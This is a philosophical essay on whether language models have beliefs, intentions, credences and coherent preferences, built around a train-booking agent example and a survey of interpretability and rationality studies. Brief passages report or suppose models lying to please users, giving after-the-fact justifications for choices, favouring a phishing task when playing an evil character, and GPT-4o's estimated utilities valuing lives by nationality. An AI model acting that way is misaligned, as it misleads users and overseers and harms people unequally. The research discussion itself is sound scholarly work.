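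In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his concern, which he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is with how we use words. He rejects some readers' interpretation that he thinks a language model can't have beliefs because it just predicts tokens. We normally use the word "belief" in situations where, if someone asks whether a pot is full, you can go and look. A simple chatbot can't do that. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers add images, web searches and robot bodies.

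By this standard the booking agent does fairly well. It can open the railway's website, read the fare's conditions and change its choice if they are not what it expected. Few language models could do this when Shanahan wrote his first paper, but by late 2026 it is routine. But one of his worries still applies. A model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the background, and the agent may similarly be responding to the word "Flex" in a fare's name rather than to the fare's conditions. Offering the agent a non-refundable "Flex" fare would test this.

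### The assistant as a role

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed keeping the everyday words without taking them literally. They describe a chatbot as playing a role, so that "it wants to help" is true of the character in the way that "he wants the crown" is true of Macbeth. In one of their examples, the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot doesn't settle on an object at the start, so if the user asks it to produce its final answer again, it may name a different one that also fits everything it has said. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the network as a simulator that generates many possible characters at once, with each new line of conversation ruling some of them out.

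A model that names an object in its chain of thought before the game starts has chosen one, so the example fits older chatbots better than current ones. The comparison with acting also has limits. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want Duncan dead, and we can say she is pretending because she has other wishes. If the network has no wishes, it is unclear what makes its performance a pretence. The agent's performance also has real effects, since it spends the £120, whereas the actor doesn't kill anyone. Shanahan himself expects that longer lifetimes and lasting memories would narrow the gap between playing a role and having desires.

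### The case for beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein ask two questions: whether a language model has inner representations of the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them. A system needs both to have beliefs and desires.

They think the evidence for representations is strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, the network mentioned earlier that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built it, trained small separate programs, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But a probe might recover the list of moves from the activity and compute the board from that. To rule this out, the researchers altered the activity as if a disc had changed colour, and the network's moves changed to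 suit the new board. The network also did equally well in games that started with a move they had left out of its training.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action, where they find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. They think that producing only text, as most models do, doesn't rule out having goals, since a person who did nothing but type all her life could still have them. They worry more that a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, whereas something with a goal should pursue it however the request is phrased. They offer two replies. Each conversation might contain a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing a poem has no interest in chess. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the behaviour, in which case a model that contradicts itself is lying. The second reply needs evidence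 from inside the network that the model takes one thing to be true while writing another, because otherwise any inconsistency could be counted as a lie.

They also answer an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that nobody believes something she is unable to revise. The argument is that a model can't revise anything, because its weights stay fixed after training. But the model's activity changes during a conversation. If the traveller writes that the organisers have confirmed the date, the model's next output can reflect this. Helton's condition may therefore rule out beliefs stored in the weights while allowing beliefs about what comes up in a conversation.

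Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief or the details of how networks compute. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing it implies believing it, and acting implies intending something, so ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs and intentions. They don't think invented facts and bad plans count against this, since people produce both. Their argument leaves out consciousness.

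Freire and colleagues report that Cappelen and Dever contrast today's models with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with ChatGPT. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a lasting impression may still be wrong.

The step from knowledge to belief also needs more support. *Are language models rational?* (2024) finds it too simple to argue that models have beliefs because they know the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. The argument must show that some of the model's inner states are beliefs, and many representations in human minds are not beliefs. The traveller can picture her train breaking down without believing that it will. If the train runs on time, there is nothing wrong with her picture, whereas a false belief is defective.

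### What would a belief look like inside a network?

Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein try to say what researchers should look for in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Suppose a team finds a pattern of activity that seems to mark statements as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating it as something like belief:

- *Accuracy.* The pattern should generally mark true statements as true in areas where we would expect the model to be well informed.
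- *Coherence.* If it marks "The fare is refundable" as true, it should mark "The fare is not refundable" as false.
- *Uniformity.* The same pattern should do this for train fares, chemistry and the capitals of Europe.
- *Use.* The network should rely on the pattern. If researchers reverse it for "The fare is refundable", the agent should look for another fare.

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test, but it provides the weakest evidence of belief. In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that seemed to separate true statements from false ones often failed when the statements contained a "not". The probes had evidently learned something that merely correlated with truth in the original examples. Even a probe that passed this test might be detecting an attitude other than belief. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language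 models* that if a model's desires happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could identify those statements by measuring desire.

Changing the activity, as Li's team did with Othello-GPT, gives better evidence because it shows that the network uses the state. It doesn't settle whether the state functions enough like a belief to count as one, which is a question about the concept of belief rather than the network. Failing to find such a state proves little, since the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Herrmann and Levinstein judged the evidence available in 2024 inconclusive.

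### How sure is a model?

Researchers often report that a model is, say, 75 per cent confident in an answer. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean such reports literally. Many researchers want to build honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a careful expert. This distinction makes sense only if the model has some confidence to report. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they regard the evidence as inconclusive and doubt the methods for measuring credences.

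The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask it for a number. But the software picks each token partly by chance, so the same model may output 75 per cent on one run and 90 on the next. Researchers can instead ask a question 100 times and count the answers. If 95 of the answers are that the fare is refundable, they infer a credence of about 95 per cent.

The trouble is that the count depends on settings that the user chooses. The network gives every token *k* a score *x<sub>k</sub>*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

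*p<sub>k</sub>* = e<sup>*x<sub>k</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> e<sup>*x<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup>

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 1 and nothing else matters. At a temperature of 1, "yes" gets a probability of 73 per cent. At 0.5 it gets 88 per cent, and at 2 it gets 62 per cent, although the network is the same each time. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is usually 1, and letting the software choose among all the tokens. They say this removes the distortion but doesn't explain why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief.

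A third method is to read credences directly from the network's probabilities. This is difficult because the network assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to the propositions that credences are about. Suppose that, after "Is this fare refundable?", the network gives 55 per cent to "Yes", 15 per cent to other ways of saying yes, 10 per cent to ways of saying no, 12 per cent to "Probably" and the rest to irrelevant words. The credence could be 55 per cent, 70 if we count every way of saying yes, or 87.5 if we divide that 70 by the 80 per cent given to yes and no answers together. This last figure ignores "Probably", which expresses some confidence, and nobody has a principled way to include it. The numbers may also change if we reword the question.

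These objections are strongest against exact figures. If a model calls the fare refundable in nearly every run and under every wording, but its answers are split on whether the date will move, an interpretationist has good reason to say that it is more confident about the fare than about the date. A representationalist would still want to find the internal state responsible for those answers.

### Aims and side effects

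Intention matters to any charge of malice, because harming someone on purpose differs from only expecting the harm. For Anscombe, an act is intentional if we can properly ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason for acting. If we ask a booking agent why it paid more, it will answer that the date might change. But this answer shows its intention only if the agent acted for that reason, and a model could produce the same sentence afterwards to fit the purchase. One reason for doubt is the evidence from the car-wash question that a model may settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning.

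Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes what intentions do. A traveller may want to attend a conference and also want to attend her sister's wedding on the same day, but she can't sensibly plan to do both. Once she intends to go to the conference, she works out how to get there, rejects options that conflict with going, and stops weighing the choice unless something changes. People don't treat the expected side effects of a plan this way. In Bratman's example, a marathon runner knows that he will wear down his shoes, but he doesn't look for ways to do it, and he hasn't failed if they don't wear out.

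Researchers at Anthropic have found a state in Claude that plays part of this role, as Beckmann and Butlin recount. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern of activity for "rabbit" had appeared before Claude wrote the first word of that line, and it then steered the choice of words towards the rhyme. The philosopher Iwan Williams argues that such states perform essential functions of an intention. However, this plan covered one line of verse, while the intentions Bratman describes can guide a person for years. In longer tasks, an AI agent often writes down its plan and rereads it at each step. People do the same with to-do lists, and a list reflects an intention only if they use it to decide what to do.

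A formal definition by Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors separates aims from side effects. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), they propose, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome of its act if some other act would have been at least as good for its purposes had the outcome been certain anyway. (The full definition uses causal models and covers cases where several outcomes motivate an act together.)

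Suppose the agent values a seat on the train at 200 points and the right to a refund at 60, and loses one point for each pound it spends. Buying either ticket also adds the traveller to a mailing list, which subtracts 5 points. The refundable ticket is worth 200 + 60 − 120 − 5 = 135. The table gives each option's value as things are, and then its value if one outcome were certain whatever the agent did.

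| Option | As things are | Seat certain | Refund right certain | Mailing list certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable ticket | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Non-refundable ticket | 115 | 115 | 175 | 115 |
| No ticket | 0 | 200 | 0 | −5 |

If the traveller already had a seat, it would be better to buy nothing, so the agent intended to get her a seat. If the railway refunded every ticket, the cheaper one would be better, so the agent also intended to secure the right to a refund. But if she were going to be added to the mailing list anyway, the refundable ticket would still be best, so the agent foresaw that she would be added but did not intend it.

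Researchers can use this test without knowing the agent's values. They can tell a model that a colleague has already reserved a seat and see whether it still buys one. If it does, they need to check that it took in the information. The test also applies only to something we already regard as an agent. A thermostat turns on the heating and would leave it off if the room were going to be warm anyway, but few people think it intends to warm the room.

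### The network's attitudes or the character's?

If we say "the model" wanted to protect the traveller's money, we could mean the network or the assistant character it portrays. David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to discuss such cases without first settling what real belief requires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour fits the belief roughly as an interpretationist would demand. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach deals with the mechanics of these systems and leaves out experience. The term can also hide practical differences between people and models. A person who believes today that the date may change will normally believe it tomorrow, but the model may have no trace of that belief in a new conversation.

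According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers thinks that whatever we talk to in a conversation should process our words, last through the conversation and form a single system, with coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. He chooses the thread of conversation, which survives a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model can't use the old one's internal vectors and has to process the whole transcript again with its own weights. Suppose the old model plans to end a line with "rabbit", and the switch comes after the words "His hunger". The plan would be lost, and the new model might end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that if there are any minds in a conversation with two models, there are two.

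Some attitudes also appear to vary with the character a model portrays. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Oscar Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity that tracks how much a model favours a task. When the model portrayed its usual assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up passwords. When it portrayed an evil character, the pattern was strong for the phishing email. Another team found that a pattern for truth and falsehood also changes with the character. These results are evidence against the view that the network has its own fixed opinions and the character affects only how it expresses them.

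The change doesn't always go so deep. A third team found that models which play historical figures convincingly still represent most of the same statements as true. An assistant playing Charles Darwin therefore seems to keep something like its own view of the facts, as an actor does, though a deeper change of character can alter that view. Shanahan's comparison with role-play fits the Darwin case better than it fits the deeper change.

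If attitudes belong to characters, one conversation could contain several minds in turn. The difficulty is that a character that appears halfway through has access to everything its predecessor represented, so it would begin with someone else's beliefs and plans. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an accident drove an iron rod through his head. His friends said that he was "no longer Gage", but most people think he was the same person with a changed character. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether such a conversation contains several minds or one mind whose character changes.

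The views differ even on the ticket example. Suppose the organisers move the conference, and the agent cancels the booking and recovers the £120, but the service has switched models overnight. On Chalmers's view, the same quasi-agent made the plan and carried it out, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's, a new agent cancelled the ticket after reading the first agent's notes.

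## Can a language model be rational or irrational?

Suppose the traveller asks her booking agent how likely the organisers are to change the conference date, and it answers 70 per cent. Later she asks how likely they are to keep the original date, and it answers 40 per cent. The date must either change or stay the same, so the figures should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 110. Many people would call these answers irrational. Whether they are depends on what rationality requires and whether both answers express the beliefs of the same thing.

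### Four accounts of rationality

Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a shopper who intends to buy groceries today and believes she must get on her bike now to do it, but doesn't intend to get on her bike. We can see that these attitudes clash without knowing anything about the shop or her reasons for going. John Broome holds that rationality consists only in this kind of coherence. In one of his examples, the fish in front of Lois contains salmonella, but she doesn't know it. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she isn't irrational if she does, because her rationality depends only on what is in her mind. To be structurally rational, a model would need attitudes, and they would have to fit together.

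Instrumental rationality means taking the necessary means to one's ends, which the shopper fails to do. Stephen Darwall argued in 1983 that this, too, is only a requirement of coherence. Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. She is irrational, but it doesn't follow that she has any reason to use a cleaver, since she could also become coherent by giving up her intention to kill Jay. A booking agent would be instrumentally rational if it had a goal, good or bad, and did what it believed was necessary to achieve it.

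Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord think being rational means responding correctly to the reasons one's evidence makes available. They can agree with Broome about Lois, because she has no evidence of salmonella. But they can also call someone irrational for betting his life savings on a horse, even if his beliefs and intentions fit together. A model would meet this standard if it recognised the possible change of date as a reason to buy a refundable ticket and bought one for that reason.

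Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for a concept of rationality suited to agents with limited cognitive powers, according to Wheeler's *Bounded Rationality* (2024). Simon thought that such an agent often does well to take the first option that is good enough, because searching for the best one takes time and effort. By this standard, an agent that compared 20 trains and missed another that was £2 cheaper could be perfectly rational. So could an agent whose beliefs are not fully coherent, since nobody can check all their beliefs against each other.

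An agent can meet one of these standards while failing another. Suppose the evidence permits either 60 or 61 per cent confidence that the date will move, and so either 40 or 39 per cent that it will stay. Someone who is 61 per cent confident that it will move and 40 per cent confident that it will stay has two reasonable opinions, but they are incoherent together because they add up to 101 per cent. A baseball fan who overestimates her evidence that the Orioles will win has a belief without enough support, but it needn't conflict with her other beliefs. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021) argues that structural rationality, or coherence, isn't responsiveness to reasons of any kind. If that is right, a high score for coherence doesn't by itself show that a model responds to reasons.

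### A bet that always loses

If the booking agent treated its figures as fair prices, it would pay 70p for a bet that returns £1 if the date moves and 40p for one that returns £1 if it stays. It would spend £1.10 and get back £1 whatever the organisers decided. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If the prices added up to 90p, a bookmaker could buy both bets from the agent and make 10p. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that probabilities for a finite set of events are safe from Dutch books if and only if they obey the laws of probability.

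*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can break these laws. It may give different probabilities to the same event when the event is described in two ways. It may give an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, such as rating the date moving to May as more likely than the date moving at all. Or its probabilities for a full set of alternatives may not add up to 1, as in the booking agent's case.

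But the agent placed no bets and had nothing to lose, so it isn't obvious that it has failed at anything. Several philosophers, including David Lewis and David Christensen, deny that the loss makes incoherent people irrational. The loss is purely hypothetical, and only someone who knew all about a person's mental states could exploit her. On their view, a Dutch book reveals a fault that was already there, and people who never gamble can have it too. If so, a model isn't exempt just because it doesn't bet.

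We can also show what is wrong with the figures without mentioning money. Suppose we score a forecast by adding the squares of its errors, so that a lower score is better. The agent's figures score 0.25 if the date moves and 0.85 if it stays. Forecasts of 65 and 35 per cent would score 0.245 and 0.845, so they are more accurate in either case. The agent could have improved its estimates without learning anything about the conference.

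This shows that the output is faulty, but the agent's answers are irrational only if they express its beliefs. An agent with nothing at stake could still have irrational beliefs, just as people can have incoherent beliefs about distant galaxies. Having nothing at stake matters more for instrumental rationality, because a system that wants nothing has no goals and so can't fail to do what they require.

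The answers must also belong to the same subject. If the traveller asked her questions in separate conversations, then on David Chalmers's view she was talking to two quasi-agents. Two people can disagree without either being irrational, even if a bookmaker could make a certain profit in the same way by selling one bet to someone who is 70 per cent sure that the date will move and the other to someone who is 40 per cent sure that it will stay.

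### Too incoherent to be irrational?

Interpretationists have a further reason to doubt that incoherence always amounts to irrationality. Donald Davidson considered how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from his behaviour. If the stranger takes an umbrella, the interpreter may suppose that he expects rain and wants to stay dry. This explains his behaviour only if she assumes that he acts sensibly given his beliefs and desires. Without that assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity, he might equally expect sunshine and want to get wet, and any behaviour would fit any set of beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett's method of predicting a system's behaviour is similar. We work out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires.

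Davidson also thought that a belief gets its content partly from its connections with other beliefs. Suppose someone says that the date of a conference may change, but thinks that conferences are a kind of fruit and that dates never change. On Davidson's view, he doesn't share the traveller's belief. Alex Worsnip makes a related but more limited claim about attitudes. He thinks the shopper doesn't really intend to go shopping if she is fully aware that she must get on her bike now, doesn't intend to, and has no tendency to change her mind about anything.

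If having attitudes requires a fair amount of rationality, there is a limit to how irrational anything can be. If the agent's estimate for the same event jumped between 70, 15 and 90 per cent whenever the traveller changed a comma, no degree of belief would explain these answers better than any other, so the agent would have no beliefs that could conflict. It would be arational, and more erratic answers wouldn't make it more irrational.

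Any such threshold must be low enough for people to meet, and people are often incoherent. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman with a history of political activism. Most judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet nobody concludes from this mistake that the participants had no beliefs about Linda. Some inconsistency may even be reasonable. For example, an author may believe every claim in her book and still acknowledge in the preface that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

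Defenders of charity can accept these examples because they require attitudes to be only largely coherent. The participants who made the mistake about Linda still found the laboratory, read the questions and presumably got home afterwards, and psychologists can predict their mistake. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models' judgements often broke the laws of probability too, in systematic ways that resemble human errors. If people can make such errors and still have beliefs, the errors can't show on their own that a model has none. But the rest of a person's life provides far more evidence of attitudes than a chatbot's answers do. A language model agent that books trains and corrects its own mistakes provides more evidence than a chatbot.

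Representationalists don't have to accept this argument. If they found states in the network that represented two conflicting claims and played the role of beliefs, they could call the system irrational however chaotic its behaviour was. *Are language models rational?* argues that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. If so, some models could be irrational and others arational.

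### What a rationality score measures

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (September 2025) brought together tests from six fields: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality. They gave language models the questionnaires, puzzles and games that researchers use with people, then compared the scores with published human results. More advanced models generally did better than people on scientific reasoning and on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They did worse than people on inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. In game theory, people averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one model, Google's text-bison, scored higher, at 0.78, and the lowest-scoring model got 0.36.

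These scores measure very different things. Some come from self-report questionnaires, in which all the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves. Even the advanced models were prone to the better-than-average effect, the tendency to overrate oneself. Other scores come from games, which reward different conduct. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a model scores well by betraying the other player. When the game has no fixed end, the benchmark rewards players for maximizing their combined earnings, so a model that always cooperated would look irrational in the first game and rational in the second. Zhou and colleagues also warn that models may have seen the questionnaires in training, and the models they tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

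### Are their probabilities coherent?

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran a more focused test. They showed 15 models 60 days of a share's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They used 14 ranges, many of them overlapping, and asked each question in a separate session. This produced 365,100 forecasts. They measured incoherence by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee for every £1 of bets.

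If the bookmaker sells the booking agent two bets that each return 50p, he collects 35p and 20p at the agent's prices. He pays out 50p whatever happens, so he makes 5p. In the share test, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.2p for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9p for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent model, about four times as incoherent as the booking agent by this measure.

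The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although someone can be coherent and completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

They then studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely. Adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" to the request made its forecasts less coherent. The effect was larger when the user wrote that she felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. Since 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five runs, these mistakes weren't random. But when the researchers asked all 14 questions at once, the incoherence almost disappeared.

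The last result fits two descriptions of the model. If each session contains a separate subject, the single-question test compared the opinions of 14 forecasters, and their disagreement didn't make any of them irrational. If the subject is the network, it can make its forecasts agree but does so only when it sees the questions together. We would judge the model more leniently under Simon's approach, because a forecaster who sees one question can't check her answer against the others. But a person who had forgotten the earlier questions could still answer consistently if she had a settled view of the share, which GPT-OSS-120B doesn't seem to have. Andrews and Sarkar say that they measured the coherence of responses, which may not correspond to beliefs.

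*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a different law. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the main speaker will cancel at 50 per cent. It puts the chance that the date will move at 80 per cent if she cancels and 20 per cent if she doesn't. The overall chance of a move must then be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50 per cent, so an answer of 70 per cent would be incoherent. Seven leading models differed about 4.5-fold in how closely their answers followed this law. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with better coherence, and persistent incoherence was a sign that the model's answer was also wrong.

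### Are their preferences coherent?

Preferences can also be incoherent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. Decision theorists rule this out by requiring preferences to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models against four axioms, including transitivity. Another, completeness, requires that an agent, given any two options, either prefer one or rank them equally. An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the option with the highest expected utility.

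*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that as language models become more capable, they come closer to having consistent preferences and acting on them. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot." They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

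Coherent preferences can still be indefensible. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Broome could find nothing structurally wrong with this preference, but Kiesewetter and Lord could call it irrational because nationality is no reason to value one person's life at a tenth of another's.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's choices express preferences when they change with the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever option came first. They interpret this as indifference, because it consistently took the money when they offered $10,000 and the car when they offered $1,000. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tests 30 models on choices between earlier and later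 rewards, treats a choice that flips with the order of the options as a response to the form of the question, not a preference. GPT-4o's response to the different amounts is good evidence that it was doing more than picking the first option. But to show true indifference, researchers would need to find that even $3,001 was enough to make it choose the money in either order. If it wasn't, the model might have no settled ranking of the money and the car.

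Forcing a model to choose may also make it look more decisive than it is. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, when asked what they preferred and allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends", gave one of those two answers in between 48.2 and 100 per cent of cases. "Depends" can be a rational answer to a hard moral question, but it doesn't fit into a ranking.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model contains several rankings, which may explain why its preferences form cycles. Three people with coherent preferences can produce a cycle by majority vote. If one ranks tea first, then coffee and juice, another ranks coffee first, then juice and tea, and a third ranks juice first, then tea and coffee, a majority prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If a model's rankings belong to different characters,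 each character could be rational even though the network's choices form a cycle.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an option gets better or worse. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. For example, one set might describe a forest in seven states, from nearly dead to fully recovered. The researchers compared each version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a recovering forest to some other outcome, it should also prefer a more fully recovered forest to that outcome.

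The 16 model set-ups met this condition in only 59.5 per cent of comparisons on average. When the researchers asked directly which of two versions was better, the models gave the expected answer 97.3 per cent of the time, so their other choices often conflicted with their own rankings. Larger models weren't consistently more coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found. Letting models reason before answering raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Coherence also varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored 100 per cent on life and species but 47 per cent on religion, so it may have settled preferences about some subjects and not others.

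Under this score, a single changed answer out of 20 can make a whole series fail, but a series passes if the model's choices never change, however much the outcome improves. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest overall score, 80.1 per cent, but the smallest share of series with a reliable upward trend, 58 per cent. In some series without such a trend, the other option may have been better than all seven versions of the outcome. In others, the model may have looked coherent because it ignored the improvements.

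### Matching reasons or responding to them

A student who copies the right answer from her neighbour believes what the evidence supports, but not because of the evidence. Similarly, a booking agent could buy the right ticket without responding to the reason for buying it. Good scores for coherence or accuracy don't show whether a model is responding to reasons or only doing what they support.

*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current language models already show some reasons-responsiveness, and that this doesn't require perfect rationality. It argues that a model must keep track of its users' reasons to handle demanding conversations, and that a system able to respond to someone else's reasons could also respond to its own. But the first ability doesn't guarantee the second. A detective can work out why a thief chose a particular house without having any reason to rob it. Similarly,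 the booking agent might recognise why the traveller wants a refundable ticket without having any reason of its own to buy one.

The model's own explanation won't settle whether it responds to the reason. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some of the 13 models it studied gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices typical of much simpler moral thinking. A better test is to change the reason while keeping the wording similar, and to change the wording while keeping the reason the same. The table shows how this might work with the £120 refundable ticket and the £80 non-refundable one. It compares an agent that responds to the reason with one that buys a refundable ticket whenever it sees the words "may change".

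| What the traveller writes | Agent that responds to the reason | Agent that reacts to the words |
|---|---|---|
| The date may change. | Refundable | Refundable |
| The organisers haven't found a hall yet. | Refundable | Non-refundable |
| I thought the date may change, but it is now fixed. | Non-refundable | Refundable |
| The date may change, but my employer will cover any loss. | Non-refundable | Refundable |

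Existing studies contain parts of this experiment. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) varies its description of a medical treatment that saves 100 people, to test whether the framing changes the model's choice. The coffee remark in Andrews and Sarkar's test also leaves the reasons unchanged, and GPT-OSS-120B failed that test because its forecasts changed. Ajayi and colleagues instead changed the strength of a reason. Their statistical model predicted new choices more accurately when it included the quality of each version, so the language models were responding to the improvements to some extent, though not reliably.

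An agent could pass all four rows by relying on a larger collection of verbal cues, so researchers should include reasons that are unlikely to appear in any training text. For example, the traveller could say that the organisers put a blue dot on their website whenever a date is provisional, and then send the agent to the website. The representationalists' test, which alters the network's internal state and leaves the request unchanged, would provide further evidence.

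## What is stupidity, and could a language model have it?

Most people would call an agent stupid if it bought a refundable ticket whenever it saw the words "may change", even if the traveller had just said that the date was fixed. They might mean that it has little intelligence, that it fails to use the intelligence it has, or that it doesn't care whether it gets things right. Philosophers who write about stupidity mostly treat these as different faults, but they disagree about which of them to call stupidity.

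In *A New Theory of Stupidity* (2019), the philosopher Sacha Golob distinguishes stupidity from dumbness and foolishness. Dumbness is a low capacity for the kind of information processing that IQ tests try to measure. Foolishness is bad practical judgement, such as taking absurd risks. Golob's example of someone far from dumb acting foolishly is John Allen Paulos, a noted mathematician who lost a great deal of money on increasingly ill-judged stock market bets.

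Many later writers follow the novelist Robert Musil, who gave a lecture on stupidity in Vienna in 1937. He thought one kind of stupidity is simple slowness. The other kind, which he called higher and pretentious, affects intelligent people. They take on tasks that don't suit their abilities, and their feelings push them towards conclusions that their understanding is too weak to resist. Musil thought this was the dangerous kind. *A modern calamity* (2018) discusses what Musil called functional stupidity, in which people put their minds at the service of a party, a race or a nation.

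Part of Musil's description fits language models. ChatGPT, for example, judged Amanda Guinzburg's essays with great confidence without having opened them. But Musil attributed such conduct to feelings that overpower the understanding. Nobody knows whether language models have feelings, so their behaviour may have a quite different cause.

### Rules without judgement

Immanuel Kant defined stupidity as a lack of judgement, by which he meant the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. His examples are a doctor, a judge and a statesman who know many excellent rules but can't apply them. The doctor might know everything the textbooks say about appendicitis and still fail to recognise it in a patient. Golob finds the same idea in Gustave Flaubert's novel *Bouvard and Pécuchet*, about two copy-clerks who study one science after another and fail badly whenever they try to use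 what they have learned.

Kant thought that no school could cure stupidity, by which he meant a lack of judgement. If a doctor has a second rule about when to apply the first, he needs judgement to apply the second, and a third rule would leave him with the same problem. Kant distinguished stupidity from the faults of simpletons, who can't grasp much, and of people who fall for alchemists and lottery agents.

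Falk, in *Artificial Stupidity*, applies Kant's theory to GoogLeNet, a neural network that won a contest for recognising images in 2014. He reads Kant more loosely than Golob does, as describing two kinds of stupidity: lacking the concepts that a situation requires, and having them but misapplying them. GoogLeNet contains about 5,000 filters, which detect features such as edges and dogs' noses, and sorts images into 1,000 categories. Falk counts the filters and categories as some 6,000 concepts. The network scored 93.33 per cent on images it had never seen, so he thinks it understands images of the right kind fairly well. But he concludes that it lacks judgement, because it cannot tell whether an image is of the right kind. If someone rotates an object or pastes two pictures together, it may confidently give an absurd answer.

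The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith would object that GoogLeNet only calculates. It turns an arrangement of pixels into a number, such as 72, and only a person can take 72 to mean "koala". Falk replies that this objection applies to calling computers intelligent, not to saying they behave stupidly, and he invites doubters to put words like "knows" in scare quotes. But if the network has no concepts, it can't misapply them, and "stupid" then describes only its outputs.

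A model that answers "walk" to the car-wash question can usually explain what happens at a car wash, so its mistake looks like a failure of judgement in Kant's sense. Kant held that further rules can't help someone who has no judgement, but in Jo's test, further instructions made Claude far more accurate. A model that uses a further rule well must have something that serves the same function as judgement, even if it works unreliably, as experiments with nearly identical problems also suggest.

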